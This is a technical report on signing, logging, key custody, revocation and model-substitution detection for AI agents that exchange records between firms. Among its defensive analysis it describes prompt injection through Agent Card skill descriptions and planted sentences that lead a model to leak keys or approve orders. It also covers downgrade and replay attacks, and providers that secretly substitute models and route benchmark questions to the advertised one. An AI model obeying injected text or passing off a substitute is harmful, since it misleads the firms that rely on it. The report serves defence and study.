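Waiting makes A dependent on the log's operator. Sigstore aims for its public log to be available 99.5% of the time, which allows almost 44 hours of outage a year. Old log receipts would still verify during an outage, but B couldn't get new ones. B could run its own log, but that is a lot of work, and the log would attract less attention from outside monitors. Because B would control the log, it would also do little to reassure A unless independent witnesses signed its roots.

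Existing techniques allow a compromise, though no standard specifies it for agents. B collects its records in a private Merkle tree, registers only the root once an hour, and sends each customer the inclusion proof for its own record. The public log then doesn't reveal who B's customers are or how many answers B gave, and one registration covers all the records from that hour. But B could put both "12.50" and "15.20" in the same tree and show A one and the insurer the other, each with a valid proof. An auditor would have to see the whole tree to rule this out.

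## What operations should the interface offer?

Two firms that exchange signed records need agreed ways to request, deliver, check and refuse them. No adopted standard covers all of this for agents. This section combines parts of today's agent protocols, an IETF draft for transparency logs and a research design that lets agents identify each other into an interface with eight operations.

### What A2A and MCP provide today

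Before sending B a task through A2A, A's software fetches B's Agent Card, a JSON file that lists B's address, skills and login requirements. AG2's *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for an agent toolkit, warns that anyone who can alter the card can redirect A's tasks to another server or remove a login requirement. A signature on the card is meant to prevent this. Signatures first appeared in version 0.3 of A2A, and Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, explains how version 1.0, released in March 2026, settled the details:

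1. B takes the card without its list of signatures and converts it to canonical form with JCS.
2. B signs this text together with a protected header, which names the algorithm and the key and can include a web address for the public key.
3. B adds the signature to the card's list.
4. A's software sets the list aside, converts the rest of the card to the same form, obtains the public key and verifies the signature.

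According to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, the A2A specification lets publishers sign their agent cards and advises clients to verify any signatures they find, but it requires neither. An attacker can therefore alter a card and delete its signatures, and a client that follows only this advice will accept the card as unsigned.

A valid signature also doesn't establish whose key made it. As with keys enclosed in records, A should accept only key addresses that it already associates with B. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* advertises signed cards as "cryptographic identity verification". Ghumare more accurately says that the signature protects the card's integrity and that the client has to decide separately whether to trust the organisation behind the key. A hostile firm can also sign a card whose skill descriptions contain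 a prompt injection.

The signature doesn't cover anything that A and B send each other after A reads the card, so B's answer of "12.50" is unsigned. It also doesn't cover the optional unprotected header beside the signature. The card format in Google Cloud's *AgentCard*, which predates version 1.0, has no expiry date, so an attacker could serve an old signed card with an address that B has since given up.

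MCP connects B's agent to C's price tool. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional, and its rules, which build on OAuth 2.1, apply only to servers that clients reach over HTTP. B's agent has to name the server it wants a token for, and that server has to check that the token is meant for it. This stops C from using B's token at another firm's tool. WorkOS (2026), a vendor of login software, reports that both steps are still widely omitted.

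The July 2026 revision of MCP tightened several authorisation rules. For example, B's agent must not reuse credentials from one authorisation server at another. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, stresses that these are familiar OAuth practices. A token still provides no evidence of what C's tool returned.

Neither the change list published with the revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026) nor the few changes drafted since cover signing tool descriptions. Signing matters because B's model reads the description to learn what a tool does, so a false description can mislead it. The revision also requires servers to state whether shared intermediaries may store their tool lists. If they may, B may receive C's descriptions from somebody else's cache. TLS protects only B's connection to that cache, but B could still verify a signature from C.

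There seems to be no independent count of signed Agent Cards or of MCP servers that use authorisation. The figure of 150 organisations in the Linux Foundation's title counts supporters of A2A as a whole. Lumar's *A2A agent card*, a vendor's guide to automated checks, treats unsigned cards as acceptable. One of its checks detects cards signed with a published standard's test key, whose private half anyone can look up.

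### Two models to build on

SCRAPI, the programming interface for SCITT logs, is the closest existing model for part of the interface. *SCITT Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026), which defines it, is an IETF working-group draft, and its May version expires in November 2026. SCRAPI lets anyone fetch the log's public keys from a fixed web address, and it lets B submit a signed statement and collect the log receipt.

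If registration finishes quickly, the log returns the log receipt at once. Registration may take many seconds or longer, though, and in that case the log returns a web address that B can check until the log receipt is ready. The log can also specify how long B should wait between checks.

Each error has a short title and a longer explanation. B may resend the same request after a temporary server fault, but has to correct a request that used an unsupported algorithm. But when a statement breaks the log's registration policy, SCRAPI's standard error is just "Rejected" and doesn't identify the rule. Under SCRAPI, a log should keep its old keys available for as long as anyone may need to check a log receipt signed with them. B should do the same with its own old keys so that an auditor can verify B's records from two years ago.

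SCRAPI doesn't help A and B identify each other. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, propose a handshake for this. Each agent has an identity card, signed by a central registry, with its public key and the most it may ever do. The private key stays with a separate program called the kernel. In outline, the handshake works like this:

1. A's kernel checks both identity cards with the registry.
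2. It generates a nonce $n_A$ that lasts 60 seconds, signs it and sends B the nonce and the signature $\sigma_A$.
3. B's kernel verifies the signature, generates a nonce $n_B$, signs that and sends back $n_B$ and $\sigma_B$.
4. A's kernel verifies B's signature.
5. The session gets only the permissions that appear on both cards, and B's own policy can reduce them further.
6. Each kernel issues a short-lived session token that contains these permissions and the shared secret $k = H(n_A \Vert \sigma_A \Vert n_B \Vert \sigma_B)$.

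As written, these steps have two weaknesses. Each side signs only its own nonce, so A's signature doesn't show whom A was contacting. If A contacts firm D, D can forward A's nonce and signature to B and pretend to be A. B also can't tell whether the nonce is old or already used, because B has never seen the nonce that A sent to D and the signature doesn't show when A generated it. This undermines Zou and colleagues' claim that replay is impossible because nonces expire and work only once.

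Anyone who can read the messages can also compute the shared secret, because it is derived entirely from four values that the two sides have just sent each other. InterSAGE's own threat model includes an attacker who intercepts messages on any network path.

The usual remedy for the first weakness is to have each side sign both names and both nonces. B would send

$$\sigma_B = \mathrm{Sign}(sk_B,\; H(\text{label} \Vert A \Vert B \Vert n_A \Vert n_B))$$

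and A would then sign the same values under a different label. D could no longer reuse A's signature, because it would contain D's name instead of B's. The interface proposed here can do without the shared secret, since every record has its own signature.

Limiting a session to the permissions both agents have also works badly for the valve purchase. If A's agent may place orders but not query price databases, and B's agent may query them but not place orders, the session has neither permission. The rule makes more sense for an agent that creates its own helpers.

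One part of InterSAGE would fill the gap in MCP by having a tool's provider sign a credential containing the tool's address and a digest of its interface schema. If C did this and the digest also covered the tool's description, B's runtime could check the description it received against the digest before the model read it.

Zou and colleagues leave benchmarks of their design to later papers, and SCRAPI's draft gives no timings. Judging by Liu and Yu's cloud test, the extra messages between firms, registries and logs will probably take longer than the cryptography.

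### Eight operations

The error names below continue the invented set from the checks on B's record.

| Operation | Input | Output | Typical errors | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish keys and formats | Nothing, or a key identifier | Public keys, supported versions, algorithms and record types | `no_such_key` | SCRAPI's key address; MCP's discovery request |
| Issue a challenge | The planned task and the party that wants to perform it | Nonce, expiry time and list of required evidence | `unsupported`, `too_many_requests` | InterSAGE's nonces; MCP's "input required" result |
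| Present evidence | Nonce, records and log receipts | Confirmation of receipt, or the decision itself | `malformed`, `expired`, `replayed` | The client's retry after MCP's "input required" result |
| Return a decision | The evidence and the relying party's policy | Signed acceptance, refusal or deferral, with a result for each rule | `verifier_unavailable` | Mih's results for each rule; A2A's task states for rejection and missing authorisation |
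| Issue a record | Request, output, parents and authority | Signed record | `unknown_request`, `refused_to_sign` | Liu and Yu's runtime |
| Register a record and fetch the log receipt | Signed record | Log receipt, or an address for asking again | `bad_algorithm`, `rejected` | SCRAPI |
| Query revocation | Key identifier or record digest, and a time | Signed status and the time of its last update | `unknown_key`, `status_unavailable` | Status services for web certificates |
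| Retrieve a chain | Record digest and maximum depth | Linked records, with a status for each missing one | `not_found` | Bates's categories for missing records |

A and B would both offer most of these operations. The log's operator would handle registration, and whoever issued a key would usually answer queries about its revocation.

Existing protocols can carry challenges. Since July 2026, an MCP server that needs more information can return a result marked "input required", and the client then repeats its original request with the answers. C's tool could use this to send B a nonce and ask for A's signed authority. A2A has a task state for missing authorisation, though Ghumare points out that entering this state does not authorise anything by itself.

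If the connection breaks while B is responding, the interface should let A repeat its request with the same nonce, so that B recognises it and returns the record it has already signed. Under MCP's new rules, a client in this position has to send a new request with a new identifier. If A and B followed that rule, B might do the work twice and sign two answers, perhaps with different prices. Reusing the nonce also fits Mih's rule that each request gets only one signed statement.

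Retrieving a chain raises a conflict about privacy. Under A2A's rules, as Ghumare describes them, an agent must give the same response whether a task doesn't exist or the caller may not see it, so that outsiders can't find out which tasks exist. But Bates wants firms to declare which records they are withholding. Both rules can hold if the response depends on the caller. If A presents B's signed answer, which contains the digest of C's reply, A already knows that the reply exists, so B can return `withheld`. B returns `not_found` to callers who don't present that answer.

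### A refused order for valves

A's request to B can also serve as the challenge. It contains the nonce `q8Zk3vT1mXw0`, expires at 14:20 and asks for the evidence that A's policy requires before its agent may order goods for 5,000 euros: B's record, the source records behind it and a log receipt. B's runtime sends its answer of "12.50" with this presentation:

```json
{
  "interface_version": 1,
  "operation": "present_evidence",
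  "nonce": "q8Zk3vT1mXw0",
  "output_record": "eyJ2ZXJzaW9u...",
  "source_records": [],
  "log_receipt": "0oRDoQEm..."
}
```

B has left out C's signed reply. A's verifier refuses:

```json
{
  "interface_version": 1,
  "operation": "decision",
  "nonce": "q8Zk3vT1mXw0",
  "purpose": "purchase-order",
  "decision": "refused",
  "policy_digest": "sha256:2d90...",
  "results": [
    {"rule": "signature", "result": "pass"},
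    {"rule": "log-receipt", "result": "pass"},
    {"rule": "source-records", "result": "fail",
     "error": "missing_parent", "digest": "sha256:c07d..."},
    {"rule": "revocation", "result": "not_evaluated",
     "reason": "earlier rule failed"}
  ],
  "retry_until": "2026-10-07T14:20:00Z"
}
```

The digest matches the parent listed in B's example record, so B can identify the document to send. A leaves the request open, and B can present the same record again with C's reply attached. If every rule then passes, A returns `accepted` and closes the request.

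C's reply can expose a mistake before A spends any money. If the reply reads "15.20", ordinary software in A's runtime can compare the two prices and stop the order. This works only if both firms also put the price in a machine-readable field, since comparing two free-text sentences would again require a model.

A signs its decision, as B signs its answer. B can then show that A refused and why, and A can't accept the evidence and later claim that it never received C's reply. A should verify B's signature before giving detailed reasons. A caller without a valid signature should get only an unsigned error without reasons. Otherwise, strangers could use the reasons to work out A's policy and waste its computing time on signed refusals.

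### When the verifier is down

The refusal above came from a working verifier. When the verifier is down, A doesn't know whether the evidence is good, so it should return `deferred` instead of `refused`. B then knows it doesn't have to correct anything, and the failure doesn't count against B.

A can still check signatures, digests and nonces on its own, using only the record, its copy of the request and its stored keys. It needs outside help for unfamiliar keys, revocation status and new log receipts. It could keep the last revocation status it received and set an age limit for each kind of action, such as one day for a price comparison and five minutes for an order.

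A can defer only until the record expires. B's example record expires at 14:35, so if the revocation service comes back at 15:00, A has to ask for a new price. A should also spread out its attempts, because hundreds of agents retrying at the same moment may bring the service down again. SCRAPI lets a log specify a waiting time for this reason.

It would be dangerous for A to accept weaker evidence whenever its verifier failed, because an attacker who couldn't forge B's signature could overload the verifier and send an unsigned price. An employee at A might still approve an urgent order, but A should record the approval as an exception and name the employee. A's agent should not be able to grant the exception, because its model may have read a planted sentence claiming that the verifier is down and the order can go ahead.

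### Preventing weaker checks

When A and B support several formats, they have to agree on one. In a downgrade attack, an attacker between them alters the offer so that they settle on a weaker format. Suppose A offers to accept records signed by both firms, which it prefers, or by B alone. The attacker deletes the first option, so B signs alone, and A assumes that B doesn't support the stronger format.

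A and B can detect the attack by signing what they negotiated. B's record would include

$$t = H(\mathrm{len}(o_A) \Vert o_A \Vert \mathrm{len}(o_B) \Vert o_B)$$

where $o_A$ is A's offer as B received it and $o_B$ is B's reply. A computes the same digest from the offer it sent and the reply it received. If anyone has changed either list, the digests differ and A rejects the record. TLS 1.3 protects its opening exchange in a similar way. The method works only if even the weakest option includes a sound signature. If "unsigned" is on the list, the attacker can choose it and there will be no signed digest to check.

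Attackers can exploit version numbers in the same way. In A2A, a request without a version header counts as version 0.3, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the protocol. An attacker who can remove the header can therefore make a newer agent fall back to the older rules. An interface for evidence should treat a missing version as an error.

Signing the negotiation doesn't help if B wants weaker checks. B can truthfully sign an offer with only the weakest format, even though its software supports better ones. A therefore has to set its minimum for each kind of action before it sees B's offer. It can also remember the strongest evidence B has provided and raise an alert if B later offers less. pnpm applies a similar rule to software packages, and its false alarms suggest that A will need a way to approve exceptions, such as when B replaces its signing system.

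### Versions and conformance tests

MCP's July revision is a useful model for handling versions. Every request includes its protocol version, and a server that doesn't support it returns a specific error. Servers must also offer a discovery request that lists their supported versions. The project now keeps deprecated features for at least twelve months before removing them.

Twelve months may be enough for live messages but not for records, because A's auditor may need to read a record years after both firms have stopped issuing that version. Implementers should therefore be able to drop support for creating records in an old version while still verifying existing ones. If an algorithm becomes unsafe, the verifier should accept old records only with evidence that they predate the weakness, such as an early log receipt.

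A2A's move from version 0.3 to 1.0 also shows how long a change can take. The message structure changed so much that software written for 0.3 could not read 1.0 messages. The official JavaScript toolkit reached 1.0 four months after the specification was final. There are five other official toolkits, and Ghumare notes that they are not updated at the same time. During such a change, A would have to support both versions without skipping checks just because a message used the older one.

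Both projects test whether implementations follow the specification. A2A has a kit that tests its toolkits against one another, and Model Context Protocol publishes its toolkits' pass rates, including 100% for the official Ruby toolkit. For signed records, the most important tests would be shared examples with exact bytes and expected results. One such example could have revealed the hashing error in Nandakumar and Jennings's draft. At least two independent implementations should also exchange records, because programs written by the same developer may share a misreading of the specification and still pass each other's tests.

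Most of the test suite should be cases that the software has to reject or defer: a replayed answer, the wrong recipient, a price field that appears twice, deleted signatures, a shortened list of formats, a record signed with a published test key, and a verifier that stops responding halfway through. A firm could pass every test and still set its minimum too low, because the tests don't cover its choice of policy.

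## Who holds the signing keys, and how are they withdrawn?

A's checks work only if firm B alone can sign with B's private key. If a thief copies the key, A's software will accept the thief's prices as B's. B therefore has to choose a safe place for the key, A needs a reason to believe the key is B's, and both need a way to stop trusting it.

### Where the key can sit

The worst place to keep a signing key is in a file the agent can open or in the text it passes to its model. A single sentence planted by an attacker could then make the model print the key. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), an Internet-Draft on how agents should identify themselves, forbids giving the model access to any of the agent's credentials.

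The runtime is a better place to keep the signing key, provided that nothing the agent executes can reach it. Code that the agent downloads often runs on the same machine, and an attacker who gets in through that code could copy the key, as the TanStack attackers copied an identity token, and use the key from anywhere.

A hardware security module is a device that creates the key, signs what it receives and never releases the key. An attacker who controls B's runtime can still use the module to sign things, but only until B regains control. Kasselman and colleagues recommend hardware protection where it is available but don't require it, so A can't assume B uses it.

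B can also keep the key in a remote signing service that the runtime contacts for each signature. The service can limit the number of signatures per hour, keep its own list of what it signed, and cut off one runtime without replacing the key. But each signature then needs an extra network call, which Liu and Yu's timings left out, and B's agents can't sign when the service is down. If a cloud provider runs the service, B also has to trust the provider not to misuse the key.

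None of the four arrangements stops prompt injection. If a planted instruction makes B's model write 12.50 euros when C's signed reply gives 15.20, even a hardware module will sign the answer, because it receives only a 32-byte digest and can't check the price.

As a partial remedy, Bu (2026), in a message to the IETF mailing list that discusses the draft, suggests keeping the keys behind a component that accepts only narrowly defined requests and can refuse them under its own policy. For B's answers, this component would need the whole record and C's reply, since it can't check their contents from a digest. It could then check that A's request is still open and, when both prices are in machine-readable fields, refuse to sign if they differ. It couldn't detect a wrong price that came from C.

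### Who admits a signer, and who can expel it

A's choice of trust anchors determines who can make a new signer acceptable to A and who can withdraw that acceptance. A can always remove a partner from its own list, but it often relies on others to tell it that a key is no longer safe.

| Trust anchor | Who admits a signer | Who can expel it |
|---|---|---|
| Keys published on a web domain | Whoever controls the domain | The same party |
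| Public certification authority | The authority, usually after checking control of the domain | The authority, by revoking the certificate |
| SPIFFE or WIMSE workload identity | The organisation that runs the agent | The same organisation, by refusing to renew the credential |
| Decentralised identifier | The holder | Usually nobody but the holder |
| Agent Name Service, version 2 | A registration authority, after checking control of the domain | The registration authority |

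Publishing keys on a domain is the simplest option. Rodriguez (2026), in *Agent Identity URI Scheme*, proposes that each firm put a list of its public keys at a fixed web address, with a start and end date for each. Withdrawn keys go on a second list at the same address. A thief who has B's key gains no power over firm D's agents, because D has its own domain and keys.

Rodriguez tells verifiers to check the list of withdrawn keys before they accept a signature, but also lets them store keys and fetch fresh ones when a signature fails. A signature made with a stolen key doesn't fail, so A has to fetch the list of withdrawn keys on a schedule, without waiting for a failure. The key list in Rodriguez's example is also unsigned, so an attacker who took over B's web server could add a key.

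A decentralised identifier (DID) is a name that its holder creates, along with a document listing the holder's public keys. Depending on the type of DID, software finds the document on a blockchain or a website, or derives it from the key itself. No authority has to approve the name, so usually no authority can withdraw it. A DID can show A that it is dealing with the same party as last week, but A needs other evidence that this party is firm B.

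The Agent Name Service tries to give agents a common registry. The original proposal, *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025), has a registration authority validate each agent and obtain a certificate for it, which the standard methods for web certificates can later revoke. Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, rebuild the design around domain names:

1. B asks to register its agent, and the registration authority checks that B controls the agent's domain.
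2. B gets two certificates. A public certification authority issues one for the domain, and a private one issues another for this version of the agent, under a name such as `ans://v1.0.0.research.firm-b.example`.
3. The registration authority enters the registration in a transparency log.
4. Whenever B changes the agent's software, it has to register a new version and get a new certificate for it.

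A client can settle for the certificates alone, also compare them with data in B's domain records, or check the log as well.

Courtney and colleagues motivate their proposal with the example of a payment agent that must send 50,000 dollars to a supplier. An attacker registers a domain that resembles the supplier's and gets a valid certificate for it. But their basic registration, like the certificate, checks only that the applicant controls the domain, so the attacker could also register the false agent. A firm can add its Legal Entity Identifier, a standard company number that would help expose the fake, but this is optional.

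Their rule for expulsion also has a gap. If an operator registers an agent on a domain where someone else has an active registration, the registration authority must revoke the older one. This makes sense when a domain is sold, but an attacker who briefly controlled B's domain settings could use the rule to expel B.

The April version of the draft by Courtney and colleagues is an individual submission that no IETF working group has taken up. The lead author works for the domain registrar GoDaddy, whose *Building trust at internet scale* presents the company's own registry as a proof of concept. The standard needs no new registry for domain names, but version 2 adds a registration authority, a private certification authority and a log, which somebody has to run. The trade site Techzine described the standard as needing no new registry, without limiting that to domain names.

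### Treating an agent as a workload

Firms already have ways to identify their workloads, which are running programs that need access to other systems. One is SPIFFE, a widely deployed framework that gives each program a name and a short-lived credential. The IETF's WIMSE working group is developing standards for the same purpose across more kinds of systems. Kasselman and colleagues argue that an agent is a workload that calls a model, so firms should reuse these standards instead of inventing new ones.

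B would run a SPIFFE trust domain, the set of programs whose identities B issues. When the research agent starts, a provisioning service checks evidence such as the machine it runs on and the origin of its software. If the evidence meets B's policy, the service issues a credential that ties a key to a name such as `spiffe://firm-b.example/research-agent`. The agent uses this key to open TLS connections, sign HTTP messages and obtain access tokens from other firms. The service checks the agent again and renews the credential before it expires.

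There are strong practical reasons for reuse. SPIFFE has been in use for years, and the draft by Kasselman and colleagues has six authors, including employees of AWS, OpenAI and Okta. The WIMSE working group adopted the draft, and a working-group document had replaced it by September 2026. This makes it a likelier basis for a standard than the individual proposals, though it isn't a standard yet.

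Yaron Sheffer supported the work but raised several objections in a review that Bu quotes. His most serious objection is that workload identity suits agents that a firm builds and runs itself. If B rents its research agent from a vendor, B may be unable to inspect the agent or install credentials in it. Sheffer also asked for an explicit ban on giving the model credentials and for rules on retiring agents. The July version contains the ban but still describes only how an agent gets and renews a credential.

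Another weakness is in SPIFFE itself. *What SPIFFE Answers for Workload Identity and What It Doesn’t*, a post by the access software vendor Teleport, points out that the specification leaves it almost entirely to implementers to decide which program gets which identity. A therefore can't tell from a valid SPIFFE credential how carefully B checked the agent before issuing it.

Unmitigated Risk's *Agents Are More Like Humans Than Workloads* rejects the analogy between agents and workloads. In a firm's own network, administrators know in advance which programs will connect to each other, but an agent may discover a new service mid-task and need permissions that nobody foresaw. The post favors starting from systems for human users, which already have delegation and consent, though it accepts workload identity as a reasonable fit for short, well-defined tasks.

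This objection is mostly about permissions. To accept B's record, A needs to know that the signing key belongs to B, which a workload credential can establish. A's signed request shows what B may do with the task. The objection matters more when B's agent contacts a tool that has no record of B's trust domain, because somebody then has to decide whether to accept a new trust anchor.

The draft also has a narrower purpose than the records discussed here, since it describes how an agent proves its identity during a conversation. The HTTP signing method it cites requires signatures on requests but makes them optional on responses. B could follow the draft and still send its price unsigned.

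### Rotation, revocation and short lifetimes

Rotation is the planned replacement of a key. B publishes the new key before the old one expires, so partners can check records signed with either during the change. Revocation withdraws a key before it expires, for example after a theft.

Certification authorities traditionally publish signed lists of revoked certificates. If A downloads the list once a day, it may keep accepting a stolen key for almost a day after the key's certificate is listed. A can instead ask the authority about B's certificate whenever it needs to. The answer is more current, but the authority then learns that A deals with B.

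Kasselman and colleagues see short-lived credentials as an alternative to revocation. B stops renewing the credential, and the problem ends when it expires. The cost is a steady load on the issuing service. If $N$ agents renew every $T$ seconds, the service must issue $N/T$ credentials a second. For 10,000 agents and five minutes, this comes to

$$\frac{10{,}000}{300} \approx 33 \text{ per second},$$

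or 2.88 million a day. The table assumes that each credential expires just as the next renewal is due.

| Renewal interval | Issuances per second for 10,000 agents | Longest a thief can use the credential after B stops renewing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 33 | 5 minutes |
| 1 hour | 2.8 | 1 hour |
| 1 day | 0.12 | 1 day |
| 90 days | 0.0013 | 90 days |

An ordinary server can produce 33 signatures a second, so the load is manageable. An outage is the bigger risk. If credentials last ten minutes and agents renew them after five, all 10,000 agents' credentials could expire within ten minutes of a failure, some after only five. B should also spread renewals at random, because agents that start together would otherwise all renew in the same second.

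Short lifetimes don't help while the attacker is still inside B's system. Code that can reach the key can probably request a renewal too, so B has to remove the attacker or tell the issuing service to refuse renewals.

B's partners also need to hear about a theft. Kasselman and colleagues point to the OpenID Shared Signals Framework, which lets one organisation notify others that it has ended a session or sees a raised risk. A firm that receives such a notice must stop relying on permissions that are no longer valid. But subscription is optional, and B may not know everyone who relies on its key. For instance, an insurer that received B's record from A would not be notified.

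Agent Name Service has a similar problem, because its two certificates have separate revocation systems. A client that checks only with the public authority could accept an agent whose version certificate the private authority has already revoked.

### A thief copies B's key

Suppose B signs with a key that is valid for a year. On 7 October B sends A the signed answer "12.50". A thief copies the key on 10 October, and B notices and revokes it on 14 October. If A rejects everything signed with this key, it loses up to a year of genuine records, including the 7 October answer. But A can't tell genuine records from forged ones by the signature alone.

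The thief can backdate a record, so A's auditor needs outside evidence of when the signature existed, such as a log receipt or a statement from a timestamping service.

| Outside evidence shows that the signature existed | How A's auditor should treat the record |
|---|---|
| Before 10 October | Accept it, because the thief didn't yet have the key |
| Only by some time between 10 and 14 October | Look for further evidence, since both B and the thief could have signed |
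| Only after 14 October | Reject it, unless other evidence shows that B signed it earlier |
| At no particular time | Treat it as doubtful, even if it is dated 7 October |

For records from the four doubtful days, the auditor can check whether A sent the request and whether B's signing service has the record on its list. If the firms used co-signing, A's signature on a hand-over is further evidence that it took place.

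The revocation notice should therefore contain two dates, one for the revocation and one for the suspected theft. B will often have to guess the second, and may have a reason to lie about it. If the price of 12.50 turns out to be an expensive mistake, B could claim that the thief already had the key on 6 October. Cryptography can't disprove this, but A's contract could hold B responsible for every record with a log receipt from before B reported the theft, which would also encourage B to report quickly.

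Records signed with short-lived keys still need outside evidence of when they were signed. A private key can still produce valid signatures after its certificate expires, so a thief could sign a record today with a five-minute key from last month and backdate it to when the certificate was valid. The timestamping service's key could also be compromised, and B can guard against that by using two services or a log with independent witnesses.

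### Separate roles and thresholds

Researchers designed The Update Framework (TUF) to protect software updates even after attackers have stolen some of the signing keys. It divides the work among four roles:

- The root role lists the keys for all four roles and how many signatures each role needs.
- The targets role signs the list of valid files.
- The snapshot role signs the version numbers of the current lists, so that nobody can combine old and new ones.
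- The timestamp role signs a short-lived statement of which snapshot is the latest.

Software projects use TUF, and Sigstore distributes its trust anchors with it. None of the agent drafts compared here adopts it, but B could use it to publish its agents' keys. The targets role would then sign a list of those keys instead of a list of files.

Suppose B gives five people one root key each, has them keep the keys offline, and requires signatures from any three. The timestamp key has to be on a server because it signs every few minutes. The damage now depends on which key a thief gets:

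- With one agent's key, the thief can forge that agent's records until B publishes a new list.
- With the timestamp key, a thief who also controls what A downloads can hide a new list from A until the old snapshot expires, but can't add a key to the list.
- With one or two root keys, the thief can do nothing.

A's software also refuses any list with a lower version number than one it has already seen. B can lose two root keys and still operate. To replace the root keys, B needs signatures from three of the old keys and three of the new ones, so A can follow the change from a root it already trusts. This design would also close the gap in Rodriguez's scheme, because an attacker who broke into B's web server couldn't sign a changed list.

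A threshold scheme requires more administration. A small firm may struggle to find five reliable keyholders, and if it gives several keys to one person, the threshold offers much less protection.

### Short-lived agents, copies and mass registration

Some agents exist only for a single step of a task. If B always has 10,000 agents running and each lasts ten seconds, B would have to issue 1,000 credentials a second to give each agent its own, thirty times as many as in the earlier example. B could instead have its runtime sign for all of them and name the agent in each record.

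Carleton (2026) proposes a similar shortcut for access to services. A service decides once to trust the issuer of an agent platform, then accepts any agent the platform vouches for, without registering it first. This works for agents that exist for only seconds, but it makes the platform's key far more valuable to a thief, who could use it to vouch for any number of invented agents.

Firms often run several copies of a program to share the load. *Agent Identity and Access Management*, a post on the site of the software vendor Solo.io, explains that in a common set-up all copies get the same SPIFFE identity. This is fine for ordinary programs, whose copies behave alike. But copies of an agent can behave differently because each has its own history and context, so an auditor may need to know which copy gave a particular answer. The post proposes an identity for each copy, but leaves open how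 to write access rules for thousands of changing names. For B's records, it seems more practical to keep one identity for access rules and put the copy's number in the signed record. If B wants to be able to expel a single copy, each copy also needs its own key.

An attacker could also register thousands of agents at once. If A limited each unknown agent to ten free price queries, for example, the attacker would get round the limit by switching to a new agent. New DIDs cost almost nothing, and the owner of one domain can create countless subdomains. Courtney and colleagues deliberately keep the requirements for registration low. A should therefore apply its limits to the organisation behind the agents, though an organisation known to A only by a cheap domain name can come back under a new one. Requiring a company number would make this harder, but would also exclude individuals and small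 projects that don't have one.

### Records that must last for years

By the time A's auditor needs one of B's old public keys, B may have closed and let its domain expire. A new owner of the domain could publish different keys at the same address. A should therefore store B's public key, its certificates, the log receipt and the revocation status at the time with the record. Sheffer also asks in a review how long a retired agent's name should stay on file, and in which registry. The July version of the draft by Kasselman and colleagues doesn't cover this.

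A sufficiently powerful quantum computer would create a larger problem, because it could compute B's private key from the public key. Ed25519, the signature scheme in several of the drafts for records, would no longer be safe. NIST standardised a replacement, ML-DSA, in 2024. Its middle version, ML-DSA-65, has much larger signatures:

| | Ed25519 | ML-DSA-65 |
|---|---|---|
| One signature | 64 bytes | 3,309 bytes |
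| Ten signatures | 640 bytes | 33,090 bytes |
| One public key | 32 bytes | 1,952 bytes |

A task with ten signatures would need about 33 kilobytes for them, which is still small enough to send in the body of a message. But one ML-DSA-65 signature takes 4,412 characters as text, so two in one HTTP header line would exceed the limit of about 8 kilobytes that some common web servers set.

Short-lived certificates add up faster. Each contains a public key and the issuer's signature. With 2.88 million certificates, the keys and signatures alone would grow from about 0.28 to 15 gigabytes a day, so B might prefer longer lifetimes or fewer separate identities.

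B can't re-sign every old record its partners hold, but a log can protect them together. Hash functions such as SHA-256 should withstand quantum computers much better than Ed25519. If the log's operator signs the current root of the Merkle tree with ML-DSA before quantum computers can break Ed25519, that one signature covers every entry in the tree. The log would then still show that B's old Ed25519 signatures were made before anyone could forge them with a quantum computer.

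## Can an agent prove which model and software it runs?

Even if B's key is safe, B's signature doesn't show which model wrote the answer. B might charge for comparisons by a large, expensive model and quietly run some of them on a cheaper one, which researchers call model substitution. Chueayen's record format has a field for the model's name, but the issuer fills it in, so a false name gets a valid signature too. If B rents its model through an application programming interface (API), as many firms do, the provider can make the same switch without B's knowledge, because the API returns text but reveals little about the machine behind it.

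### Identifying a model by its answers

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested whether a customer could detect model substitution from outside. A provider can save money by quantising a model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits so that it needs less memory. The researchers trained text classifiers on answers from four models and from quantised copies of the same models. The classifiers were right between 48.7% and 51.7% of the time, which is no better than chance. In earlier research, classifiers of this kind had told unrelated models apart about 98% of the time, and larger from smaller models of one family about 80% of the time. Output text can therefore reveal a swap to a different model, but may not reveal a subtler change such as quantisation.

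Asking the model what it is doesn't help much. In tests, models could name their family but not reliably their size, and a hidden instruction to claim to be Meta's Llama often changed the answer. Original models and their quantised copies scored almost the same on benchmarks. A provider can also recognise benchmark questions and send only those to the advertised model.

A statistical comparison with answers from a trusted copy worked better for large models, as long as the provider replaced every answer. When only 20% of the answers came from the quantised copy, the test flagged the provider about 5% of the time, the same rate at which it would flag an honest one. The best signal came from log probabilities, which show how probable each piece of text was under the model. Some providers return them, but they can stop doing so, and the auditor needs a copy of the model for comparison.

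Honest providers also differ from one another. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services with random choice switched off, and the answers never exactly matched those from their own copies of the same models. *API-TAIL*, a more recent paper, tries to allow for this variation. For an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, *API-TAIL* (2026) computes

$$z = \frac{-\log P_T(y \mid x) - \mu_T}{\sigma_T}$$

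where $P_T$ is the claimed model's probability of that answer at temperature $T$, a setting that controls randomness. The other two values are the mean and standard deviation of $-\log P_T$ for answers that the claimed model writes itself. A large $z$ means that the answer would be surprising from the claimed model. An honest answer may look odd at one temperature, but a substitute writes some answers that look odd at all of them.

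*API-TAIL* evaluated its method on 143,955 responses from 26 honest endpoints and seven that served substitutes. It reports that competing tests that tolerate the same range of honest settings had no power to detect 10% substitution with 200 requests. The method needs the claimed model's probabilities, which are available for open models such as the Qwen and Gemma models in the evaluation. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) instead compares a reseller's answers with a fingerprint from a reference endpoint. This could also work for closed models if the auditor trusts the reference.

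These tests may help B choose a provider, but they rely on many answers from it. They can't settle A's dispute about one answer, because nobody can detect partial substitution from a single response.

### A report signed by the processor

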